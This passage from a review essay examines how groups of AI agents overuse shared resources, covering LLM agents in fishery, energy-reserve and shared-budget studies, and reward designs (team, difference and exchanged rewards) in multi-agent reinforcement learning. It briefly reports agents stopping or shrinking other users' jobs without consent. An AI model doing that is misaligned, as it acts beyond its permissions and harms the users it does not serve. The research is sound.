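where d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and one who had earned 0.1 more 52.5 percent of the time. The pull towards better-paid choices was therefore weak, but it lasted for 2,000 generations. A few users also changed their model or attitude at random.

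The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-pool game, the best possible harvest is 42 units per agent. An efficiency of 91 percent corresponds to 38.6 units per agent, and the large groups' 15 percent corresponds to 9.7. Agents in the large groups therefore collected a quarter as much, even though the amount of resource per agent was the same.

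Copying favours selfish strategies in large groups because those groups are all alike. Within any group, an agent that takes more earns twice as much per round as one that holds back. Agents that hold back can earn more on average only if they tend to be in better groups. Suppose that half of all agents always hold back, the other half always take more, and groups form at random. The rules then give these average harvests over 20 rounds:

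| Group size | Agents that hold back | Agents that take more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 6.9 | 12.8 |

An agent makes up a quarter of a group of four, so it noticeably improves its own group by holding back. Some small groups also happen to contain no greedy agents, and their members collect 40 units each. But nearly every group of 64 has close to 32 greedy agents, far too many for the stock to survive. The greedy agents then earn almost twice as much as the others, and more users copy them.

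Greedy and restrained agents can coexist even in small groups. If 90 percent of the agents hold back, a greedy agent in a group of four collects 36.8 units on average and a restrained one collects 34.9.

Willis and colleagues say cooperation probably survived in groups of four because of this sorting of agents into better and worse groups, known as group selection. Group selection can't fully explain the 91 percent efficiency in the common-pool game. By the end, 84 percent of users in that condition had chosen Gemini, and almost half of them had asked it for selfish strategies. In small groups, even those strategies took little enough to preserve the stock. When the researchers made copying four times as sensitive to earnings, 87 percent of users ended up with selfish Gemini strategies, yet efficiency rose to 94 percent. In groups of 64, the same change reduced efficiency from 15 to 8 percent.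 The gap between small and large groups therefore remained, but the high efficiency in small groups depended on which models were available to copy.

The public goods result is harder to interpret because the return on contributing falls as the group grows. The game works like the contribution game of Geng and colleagues, but with a fixed multiplier of 2, so an agent gets back 2/n of what it contributes. That is 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A multiplier of 32 in the larger group would have kept the return at 0.50. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop from 65 to 4 percent comes from group size itself and how much from the lower return.

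### One agent for each person

The programs in these games had two possible actions and no way to communicate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave current models ordinary office and household tasks and let them exchange messages. The researchers did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The paper mentions a similar arrangement already in use outside the laboratory, a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add to one group order.

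They built four environments with 77 scenarios in total, and in each environment they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the environments, researchers share a budget for running jobs on AI models overnight, programmers share the machines that test their code before a release, patients compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends place a group order or book a trip together. The table shows how close two of Anthropic's models came to the best possible result in the first three environments.

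| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the team did.

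The shared budget is the closest of the four to a commons, although it does not regrow. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but the budget is only 100 million. The jobs start automatically and, if nobody intervenes, use up the budget in a little over five hours, before any has finished. The same budget would cover all forty jobs for an important launch review and five of the ten experiments for a research paper. Two of the four researchers tell their agents that their own jobs can wait or be cut.

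So the agents can waste this budget by doing nothing, even if none of them is greedy. Inaction was more common in larger teams. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the number of active agents per team fell from 2.6 to 1.6 on average. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of larger teams were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially tokens spent on unfinished jobs. They think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. However, they used different scenarios for each team size, so the number of agents was not the only difference between the teams.

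Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it in the same scenario. Similarly, agents in the orchard preserved apples by attacking each other with the beam.

In the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment, which the agents were often too reluctant to do. When Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone. Messaging didn't necessarily help. Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not send messages succeeded in 81 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for teams that could do both.

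### Which fixes worked

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the shared-budget setup raised the team's score at every size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. Teams with a lead and instructions to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the coordinator, because every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good per token, while the coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone."

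Teams did not always need a lead. In the code release, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without one. In the clinic, firmer booking rules and reminders for agents to act on what they heard raised the Opus 5 team's result from 71 to 95 percent, above its result with a coordinator.

In group orders, a common problem was that an agent placed the order before reading the others' messages. The researchers reran failed episodes to test possible fixes. With Opus 5, 46 percent of reruns succeeded without any changes, and 47 percent succeeded when only a lead could place the order. When the agent could not order until it had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded.

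Rules and information could recover much of the loss while each agent still worked for its own user, so that part of the loss came from poor coordination. The team lead is less clear evidence, because the researchers also told the other agents to accept the lead's decisions, which changed what they were trying to do. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every user's request in one place, so the gap between coordinator and team can't be used to measure selfishness.

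### Draining a reserve that patience would have saved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose a setting where they could calculate what self-interested agents should do. Four agents shared an energy reserve, which they emptied once demand exceeded its maximum renewal rate. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and could cover 7.25 from its own daytime surplus, leaving 2.75 to take from the reserve, or 11 for the group.

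In the scarcest condition, the reserve could renew at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round. To stay within that limit, each agent had to use about 0.46 kilowatt-hours less, under 5 percent of its nightly demand. Once the reserve was empty, it stopped renewing, and every agent lost the full 2.75 kilowatt-hours. The agents were warned in their instructions that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort they emptied the reserve or came very close. They then had to take electricity from the grid, at least 93 percent of it in the second half of the run.

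Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with two calculations. In the first, a planner chose one policy for all four agents to maximise the group's electricity service, and the reserve lasted. In the second, each agent maximised only its own service. The reserve still lasted if agents valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but at 90 percent they drained it about as badly as the language models did. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, but do not claim to have measured how much the models value the future.

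The second calculation shows that four self-interested agents could have kept the reserve going, but not that any one of them would have gained by cutting back alone. It assumes an equilibrium, in which each agent benefits from restraint because the others also hold back. An agent may have little reason to save energy for the other three if they are already draining the reserve. The agents could not talk or see each other's past withdrawals, so they had no direct way to tell whether the others were holding back.

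### Misjudging the resource or acting selfishly

A language model may empty a lake because it miscalculates how fast the fish regrow, or because it correctly predicts that the other agents will catch what it leaves. GovSim's results fit both explanations, because even an agent that calculates regrowth correctly has a reason to overfish. A ton of fish left in a half-empty lake grows to two tons, but if five agents share those equally, each gets only 0.4 tons, which is less than the ton the first agent gave up.

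Piatti and colleagues tested the first explanation by adding a sentence to the prompt, telling the agents the sustainable limit and that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Groups then lasted significantly longer. The sentence didn't change what a selfish agent could gain by overfishing, so many of the agents had probably misjudged the resource. It may also have led them to think about the group, since it described the effect of everyone overfishing.

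In another of their experiments, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

More careful thinking should help agents that have misjudged the resource, but it could also help selfish agents pursue their own gain more effectively. At high reasoning effort, Gemini came much closer to preserving the energy reserve. Its average shortfall below the level at which the reserve renews fastest fell from 46 to 10 percent. GPT and Grok did not improve. Gemini's agents may therefore have been miscalculating, while the other two models' losses either had another cause or came from errors that extra thinking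 did not fix.

Willis and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes, because they gave each model the complete rules and varied only the requested attitude. But a word in a prompt sets a motive imprecisely. In the common-pool game, all three models produced strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". An agent asked to book a dinner has no such label, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour how selfish it is.

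### Few studies vary the number of agents

Most of the evidence comes from studies that each tested a single group size. GovSim and Rehm's version used five agents, as did the replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025). The energy reserve study used four. Results differ widely even at a fixed size. In a similar game, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) found that four equal agents kept a shared fund close to its maximum, but that the fund collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

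Willis and colleagues varied group size widely, but they used small models at low reasoning effort and games with two choices. Their imitating users also ignored factors other than earnings, such as the trouble of switching to another model. Paliskara and colleagues used stronger models and more realistic tasks, so repeating their experiments takes a lot of computation. A single run through all 74 scenarios in MAMUBench, the benchmark they made from three of their environments, takes a team of Opus 5 agents about 3.4 billion tokens.

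The controls that the orchard experiments need would be easier to apply in GovSim. An experimenter could run it with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 agents, giving the lake 20 tons of capacity per agent, and ask the agents to maximise their own catch in half of the runs and the group's catch in the other half. If a lone agent emptied the lake, it would have misjudged the resource, since it had no other agents to compete with.

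## Paying agents for the group's result

Researchers can tell a language model to maximise the group's catch. For an agent that learns from reward, the closest equivalent is a team reward, which removes the conflict of interest by giving every agent a reward based on what all of them collect. In the fishery with ten agents and K = 100, an agent that increases its effort from 5 units to 6 raises its individual reward by 0.44 but lowers its team reward by 0.01, so only the individual reward gives it a reason to overfish.

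But the agent now has to detect a drop of 0.01 in a total of 25 while nine other agents are also changing what they do.

### Why the signal weakens

Suppose that each of N agents adds an independent amount to the total, and that each amount varies from episode to episode with variance σ². The total then has variance Nσ², and an agent's own behaviour accounts for

σ²/(Nσ²) = 1/N

of it. In a group of ten, nine tenths of the variation in an agent's reward comes from the others. The number of episodes an agent needs to detect a given improvement is proportional to the variance, so it needs about ten times as many as it would with an individual reward. Paying the average instead of the sum doesn't help, because the agent's own effect shrinks by the same factor as the noise.

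Working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem. The agents also have to connect a shortage with picking that happened much earlier.

Agents with a team reward may also become lazy, since each earns as much as its teammates even if it stands still. Suppose one of two agents has learned to pick apples well, while the other still moves at random, gets in the first agent's way and takes apples that should have stayed on the tree. The team then earns most when the second agent does nothing, so it learns to do nothing and gets no practice at picking.

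The harm from idle agents depends on the task. In Commons Harvest, one good picker can collect a large harvest alone. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues found that at least three agents had to clean the river before apples would grow, so idle agents can leave the group with no harvest.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward keeps the incentive of a team reward but removes much of the noise. It pays agent i

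Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the group's total and G₋ᵢ is what the total would have been without agent i's action. Nothing agent i does can change G₋ᵢ, so any change in its behaviour alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Whatever the others would have collected anyway cancels out. If the agents worked in separate orchards, Dᵢ would be agent i's own harvest, with no noise from the others at all.

In the static fishery, the total catch is E(1 − E/K), and without agent i it would be (E − eᵢ)(1 − (E − eᵢ)/K). Subtracting gives

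Dᵢ = eᵢ(1 − E/K) − eᵢ(E − eᵢ)/K

The first term is agent i's own catch. The second is the catch the others lose because agent i is fishing. With the others' effort held fixed, Dᵢ is highest when 1 − 2E/K = 0, so the agents stop at E = K/2, the best total effort.

With ten agents at 5 units each, an agent catches 2.5 and reduces the others' total catch by 2.25, so its difference reward is 0.25. If it alone went up to 6 units, it would catch 2.94 and reduce the others' catch by 2.70, for a reward of 0.24. The group's catch would also fall by 0.01, but from 25, so the drop is a much larger share of the difference reward.

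How much noise a difference reward removes depends on the group's total effort. At the selfish equilibrium, one extra unit of effort by the others lowers the total catch by 0.83 but agent i's difference reward by only 0.18. At the best total effort, the same extra unit changes the difference reward by 0.10 but the total catch by only 0.01, because the total is at its peak. In this fishery, a difference reward therefore helps most while the agents are still far from the best outcome.

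### A bar with too many guests

The idea dates from the late 1990s, when two NASA researchers, Wolpert and Tumer, asked how to choose rewards for large groups of learning agents. Their *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) listed the tragedy of the commons among the outcomes the rewards should prevent. They noted that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a government regulating companies, because the agents have no existing goals that the rewards must accommodate.

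Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea on a bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x guests was worth

x × e^(−x/6)

to the group. This peaks at 2.21 with six guests and falls almost to zero in a large crowd. The seven nights had room for only 42 guests in total, so the best arrangement sent six agents to each of six nights and let the other 132 ruin the seventh.

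The researchers compared three rewards. The first divided each night's value equally among its guests, so each of x guests received e^(−x/6). An agent in the crowd of 132 would gain 0.31 by moving to a night with six guests, although the group would lose 0.03. With this reward, the agents spread out evenly and overcrowded all seven nights, with about 24 on each. The team reward gave each agent the value of the whole week. The difference reward gave each agent the week's value minus what that value would have been without that agent, so the same move would lower the agent's reward by 0.03.

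In a typical run, the group's average reward at week 2,000 was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with the equal share. The equal shares add up to the group's total, so dividing exactly that total among the agents doesn't prevent a tragedy. The important condition is that an agent's reward rises only when the total does.

The team reward meets that condition and eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night had any value, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in that version. The team reward worked well in small groups and worse in larger ones, while the difference reward worked about equally well at every size. The equal share did badly throughout.

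### The missing orchard

A difference reward suits the bar because each week starts afresh. An agent's absence changes the value of only one night, and the number of guests is enough to calculate that change. In a renewable resource such as an orchard, each harvest affects later growth, so the calculation has to include how the orchard would have grown without the agent.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes a method that replays one step of a simulated wildfire with and without one agent's firefighting, using the same random draw both times, and credits the agent for the burning it prevented.

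Replaying one step of Commons Harvest without an agent's pick would hardly help. The group would have one apple fewer at that step, so the difference reward would be about 1, the same as the individual reward. The harm comes over the next hundred steps. In the earlier example from the 2017 game, the group gains 1 apple now and loses 4 later, so the correct difference reward is −3. To calculate it, the simulator would have to run for many more steps, and the other agents would soon see a different orchard and behave differently.

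An algorithm can estimate the missing outcome instead. In a method called COMA, a neural network predicts the return from each action an agent could have taken. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it chose minus the average prediction for all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. The accuracy of the credit therefore depends on how well the network predicts regrowth.

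Researchers have adapted the idea to teams of language models, with mixed results. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that samples several alternatives for one agent's turn and continues each to the final result, the kind of long replay that would be necessary in an orchard. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's reward with its reward when one agent is removed. It makes an exception for the agent that writes the final answer, because without that agent there would be no answer to score.

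Removing an agent can also create a situation that never occurs in practice. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each covered one region and another combined their work into a report. A difference reward gave slightly worse clinical results than a plain team reward. One likely reason is that, with an agent removed, the combining agent had to work from unfamiliar, incomplete input, so the difference partly measured how well it handled such input.

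### Harm against noise

If a difference reward is too hard to compute, the choice is between individual and team rewards. Suppose that an action brings an agent a long-run gain of g and costs the others h in total. With an individual reward, the agent learns to take the action whenever g is positive. With a team reward, it learns to take the action only if g is greater than h, which is best for the group, but it has to detect an effect of g − h in a reward with N times the variance. The number of trials it needs is roughly proportional to

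σ²/g² with an individual reward

Nσ²/(g − h)² with a team reward

If the action harms nobody, h is zero and both rewards lead to the same behaviour, but learning it takes N times as long with the team reward. If h is greater than g, an agent with an individual reward learns the wrong behaviour however long it trains.

In a group of five, when an agent picks the apple in the 2017 example, it gains 0.2 apples and the others lose 3.2, so the team loses 3. The effect on the team's reward is 15 times as large as the effect on the picker's own, which more than makes up for the extra noise. A larger team still loses 3 apples, so the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to N. These formulas assume that the agents' harvests vary independently, and they ignore the delay before the harm appears, which slows learning under either reward.

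A team reward therefore works better when one agent's gain greatly harms the others, and an individual reward works better when that harm is small and credit is hard to assign. The experiments mostly fit this rule.

### Tasks with and without a conflict

Guo and colleagues trained the same algorithm with individual rewards and with a team reward in nine games designed as social dilemmas. The team reward gave the higher total in all nine. The smallest advantage was 58 percent, in a game based on the prisoner's dilemma. In Clean Up, seven agents with individual rewards collected nothing because hardly anyone cleaned the river. In another game, tokens became more valuable when agents gave them away, and the team reward raised the total from 105 to 505. These groups were small, which limits the noise in the team reward.

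The noise still reduced the harvest in Clean Up, as the larger harvest with mixed rewards suggests. Value decomposition, which splits the team's predicted return into a sum of individual parts, did not solve the problem. Its agents cleaned about 14 squares of river, compared with 9 for selfish agents and 110 for agents with the plain team reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that a simple sum can't capture how the agents depend on each other. For example, a cleaner's work is worth nothing unless another agent picks the apples.

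Li and Li (2024), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, found the opposite result in a task with little conflict. Simulated drones flew to inspection sites, worked there for several steps and had to return before their batteries ran out. Under the individual reward, each drone earned

(work completed by its own action) + (a bonus for remaining charge once all tasks are finished)

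with a penalty instead of the bonus if the tasks were finished but the drone lacked the charge to get home. Under the shared reward, all drones received the same amount at every step.

The researchers tested 10, 15, 20 and 26 drones, with one task for each drone. Close to 100 percent of missions succeeded at every size with individual rewards, but with the shared reward the success rate dropped sharply as the groups grew, and the largest groups failed to learn the task. On the smallest grid, with 2 to 10 drones, success rates were similar under both rewards, though drones with individual rewards usually finished sooner.

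A drone that completes part of an inspection leaves less work for the others, but the group loses nothing because it needs that work done. The individual reward is almost a difference reward here, because it measures how much the drone's own action advanced the mission. It also includes a bonus that depends on everyone's tasks, so it isn't purely selfish. The grid grew with the number of drones, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 points, so longer routes and rarer rewards may explain part of the collapse under the shared reward.

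### A team of intermediate size

Radke, Larson and colleagues argue in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) that sharing rewards can make learning easier at first and harder later. Their simplest example has two places. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward of r available at the second. An agent alone receives nothing for visiting the first place and may never learn that doing so is useful. If a team of n agents shares rewards equally, the agent receives at least r/n for that visit when a teammate collects the reward at the same moment. In a larger team, a teammate is more likely to be there to collect it.

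Each agent's reward is the team average, which in a very large team hardly depends on what any one agent does. Radke and colleagues proved that the information this reward carries about the agents' actions shrinks to zero as the team grows. Agents should therefore learn best at some intermediate team size.

In a version of the example with four places, a lone agent earned 25 percent of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67 percent, but adding more agents brought diminishing returns. Agents in larger teams also learned more similar values for all their actions, as they would if the reward gave them little information.

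In Clean Up, the average reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to be lower with more than four. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river and two picked apples. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly cleaned the same stretch, which produced few extra apples.

The four-place results are the clearer evidence, because Radke and colleagues compared each team with the best it could have done. In Clean Up, they reported the average reward per agent and kept the map the same as teams grew, so part of the drop in teams of more than four comes from more agents sharing the same resources. The agents' choices also became more random in larger teams, which suggests that they were learning less well. Because all the agents belonged to one team, team size and the number of agents changed together, so the experiment can't show whether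 six agents would have done better as two teams of three.

### Training language models as a team

Two papers from November 2026 trained language models on a team's result without estimating how much each agent had contributed. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small model, which could send each other messages but had no assigned roles. Every agent received

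R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent found the answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team that used half its allowance earned 0.875. The researchers rewarded the best outcome instead of the sum so that a larger team would not earn more merely for being larger.

To reduce the noise, eight separate teams attempted each problem. The algorithm compared each team's reward with the average of the eight and reinforced everything the above-average teams had written. This removes the effect of a problem's difficulty, but it still credits a useless message in a successful team as much as a useful one.

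In one task, each of four agents held a private number, and at least one agent had to list all four numbers in order. With the team reward, 93 percent of teams succeeded. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, 13 percent did. Sending a number helped only the sender's teammates, so under individual rewards the agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many stopped sending their own.

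The other task was to find the exit of a maze. Agents succeeded about equally often under the two rewards, at 90 and 91 percent, which Jha and colleagues attribute to the lack of any conflict. That explanation is incomplete, because under individual rewards only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything, so the agents were in a race. They had learned from demonstrations to share what they found, and their success rate was already 85 percent before reinforcement learning began. They may not have trained long enough to unlearn sharing.

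The trained teams also worked with more members than they had in training. In the number task, they kept a clear lead over both comparison methods with up to twelve agents, but all methods struggled at sixteen. These tests don't show how well a team reward works for training large teams, because every team had four members during training. Jha and colleagues expect the signal to become noisier as teams grow.

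Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained larger groups on longer tasks. A lead agent could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model with 120 billion parameters. The reward was the sum of everything the agents earned,

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

where rₖ,ₜ is the reward that agent k received at token t, and the algorithm gave every token in the group the same credit. There was also a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed.

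The researchers dealt with the noise by using a lot of data. They compared attempts at the same task in groups of 16, with 200 groups per update at first and up to 900 later. After 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set had risen from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The best number of hires depended on the task.

| Benchmark | No hires | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
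| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

Much of the improvement over a single agent came from doing more work. On the benchmarks where hiring eight agents helped, a single agent required to write as many tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long.

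These results show that agents can learn from a team reward without individual credit, at least in groups of up to nine. They don't show that a team reward works better than individual rewards, because the researchers did not train a comparison group on individual rewards. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents, since long tasks, many agents and a wide mix of tasks add noise.

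They then tested the model in games it had not trained on. In a fishing game, the agents were told the sustainable quota and asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times that amount, and the stock never collapsed. In a public goods game, they contributed 81 percent of what they had when the model had trained for 100 updates, 31 percent at 150 and about half at 200. Training on a shared reward therefore did not make the agents cooperate reliably in this game, which paid each of them separately. When they could punish each other, they contributed at least 94 percent throughout.

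## Letting agents keep only part of their own reward

An individual reward gives an agent a reason to overharvest, while a team reward is harder to learn from. A compromise is to let each agent keep part of its own reward and share the rest. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this reward exchange. If agent i collects rᵢ, it receives

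s × rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(N − 1)) × (the sum of what the others collect)

The self-interest parameter s is the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps, with the rest split equally among the other agents. With seven agents and s = 0.4, an agent that picks an apple keeps 0.4 of the reward and each of the other six gets 0.1. Rewards are individual at s = 1 and become a team reward at s = 1/N, where N is the number of agents, because every agent's harvest then counts equally.

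Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who log a shared forest and agree to give each other some of their wood. A villager then gains less from felling an extra tree, and he gains more from leaving it because he gets part of what the others later harvest from a healthier forest.

### Fewer effective competitors

In the static fishery, let e be agent i's effort and T the total effort of the others. One more unit of effort changes agent i's reward by

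s(1 − (T + 2e)/K) − ((1 − s)/(N − 1)) × T/K

The first term is the change in its own catch, of which it keeps s. The second is its share of what the others lose. In equilibrium this sum is zero and T = (N − 1)e, which gives

effort per agent = sK/(1 + sN)

efficiency = 4sN/(1 + sN)²

Without sharing, the efficiency was 4N/(N + 1)², so sharing replaces N with sN. If seven agents each keep half of their own reward, they overfish as much as a group of 3.5 would without sharing.

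| Share kept by each of 7 agents | sN | Total effort, K = 100 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 87.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 77.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.29 | 2.03 | 67.0 | 0.88 |
| 1/7 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

The share that agents can keep therefore has to shrink as the group grows. To match the 0.89 efficiency of two selfish agents, a group needs sN = 2. Each agent can keep 29 percent of its reward in a group of seven, 20 percent in a group of ten and 2 percent in a group of a hundred.

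Agents can also share too much. If s is below 1/N, each agent gives the others' catch more weight than its own, and the group fishes too little. At s = 0 nobody fishes, because an agent keeps none of its own catch and fishing only reduces the others' catch, which it gets a share of.

Whether an agent gains by picking the apple in the 2017 orchard example also depends on the product sN. Picking brings 1 apple now but loses the group 4 later. The picker keeps a fraction s of the first apple. If all agents would have collected equal numbers of the later apples, the picker loses 4/N whatever s is, so it gains only if sN is greater than 4. With five agents, each can keep up to 80 percent of its own reward without gaining from picking. With twenty, the limit is 20 percent.

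Unlike the apple, the fishery has no clear threshold. When ten agents each fish at the best level of 5 units, one that adds a whole unit gains 0.44 and lowers the group's total by 0.01, so its gain is 44 times the group's loss. If it adds a tenth of a unit, it gains 0.045 and lowers the total by 0.0001, a ratio of about 450. This ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so an agent can always benefit from some tiny increase unless agents share everything. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proved that no partial sharing makes the exact optimum an equilibrium in this kind of commons. The practical loss can still be small, such as 4 percent at sN = 1.5.

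### Seven agents that share

In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues looked for the largest s that works in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. They call this value the game's self-interest level. They started with seven agents trained on individual rewards and lowered s from 0.77 to 1/7 in nine steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. Starting from selfish behaviour made the test harder, because agents that recover from it have probably lost the incentive to return to it.

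The table shows the average total harvest near the threshold, with the standard deviation across five runs in brackets.

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 (504) |

The researchers took the largest s whose total was not statistically worse than the best total. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, so agents had to give away roughly 70 to 75 percent of what they collected.

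These estimates are rough because the steps are coarse and there were only five runs. In Clean Up, the researchers rejected s = 0.29 on a p-value of 0.06 because their cutoff was 0.1. The more common cutoff of 0.05 would have made the estimate one step higher. Agents with a lower s had also trained for longer, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training. Since every group had seven agents, the experiment doesn't test whether the workable share shrinks as agents are added.

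It does suggest that sN does not fully predict whether the orchard survives. At s = 0.33, seven agents have an sN of 2.3, yet they did badly, while groups of two, three and four selfish agents all preserved the orchard. Seven agents can strip a patch faster than three, whatever their incentives, and these seven had already learned to overharvest.

A second experiment supports the latter explanation. Willis and colleagues introduced sharing, at a fixed s, to the seven agents that had only trained alone. These agents learned to cooperate even at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. A group that has never overharvested may therefore need to share less than one that has to recover.

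In this second experiment, agents at the self-interest level did best in both games, ahead of agents with a full team reward. The researchers suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the agents' harvests vary independently and equally, the part of the variation in an agent's reward that comes from its own harvest is

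s²/(s² + (1 − s)²/(N − 1))

In a group of seven agents with a team reward, an agent's own harvest accounts for 14 percent of the variation in its reward. At s = 0.29, it accounts for about 50 percent. The advantage remains in a larger group, but the signal is still weak. With a hundred agents, the share is 1 percent under a team reward and 4 percent at s = 0.02.

In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' agents also did better when each agent counted every other agent's reward half as much as its own than under a team reward. For seven agents, that weighting is the same as s = 0.25, the value at which Willis and colleagues measured their highest total.

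Exchanging rewards can also support work that earns no reward directly. In a recording made after training in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' harvest. At s = 0.25 and a total of 4,613 apples, such a cleaner would receive 577. The six pickers would receive 673 each if they picked equally, so the cleaner would receive only about 14 percent less than a picker.

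### Sharing only with those who matter

With equal sharing, agents in a large group have to give up more of their reward, partly because most of what they share goes to agents that have little effect on them. In 2023, Willis and colleagues worked out when agents can keep more by choosing whom to share with.

They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma for n players. A player that defects gains d, while one that cooperates provides a benefit of c to the others. If the benefit goes to all the others equally, cooperation is worthwhile whatever the others do as long as s is at most

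c/(c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, each player can keep 75 percent of its own reward in a pair, 33 percent in a group of seven and 3 percent in a group of a hundred. Targeted sharing doesn't help here, because everyone affects everyone else equally.

Suppose the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. A player needs to reward only the neighbour it depends on, so it can keep c/(c + d), or 75 percent, of its own reward however large the circle is. If each player affects all the others but the effect halves with each step around the circle, players need to share only with their two nearest neighbours and can keep at least 43 percent in a group of any size.

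An orchard with widely separated patches may resemble the circle more than the fishery, since an agent that strips a patch mainly harms the others who pick there. Willis and colleagues leave targeted sharing in such games to future work. The calculation also becomes impractical in large groups, because describing a general game with 30 players who each have two choices takes about 30 billion numbers.

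### Preferences instead of payments

A designer can also make agents take each other's rewards into account without moving reward between them. The training algorithm adds a term to each agent's reward that depends on the other agents' rewards. Such terms are called social preferences.

The simplest is prosocial. It gives agent i

rᵢ + α × (the average reward of the others)

where α sets how much the others count. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same number doesn't change its best behaviour, so this creates the same incentives as reward exchange with s = 1/(1 + α). For seven agents, α has to be 6 to match a team reward. To hold sN at 2, it has to rise from 2.5 in a group of seven to 49 in a group of a hundred. A preference that prevents overharvesting in a small group may therefore be too weak in a large one.

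Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues used in their orchard, penalises differences instead:

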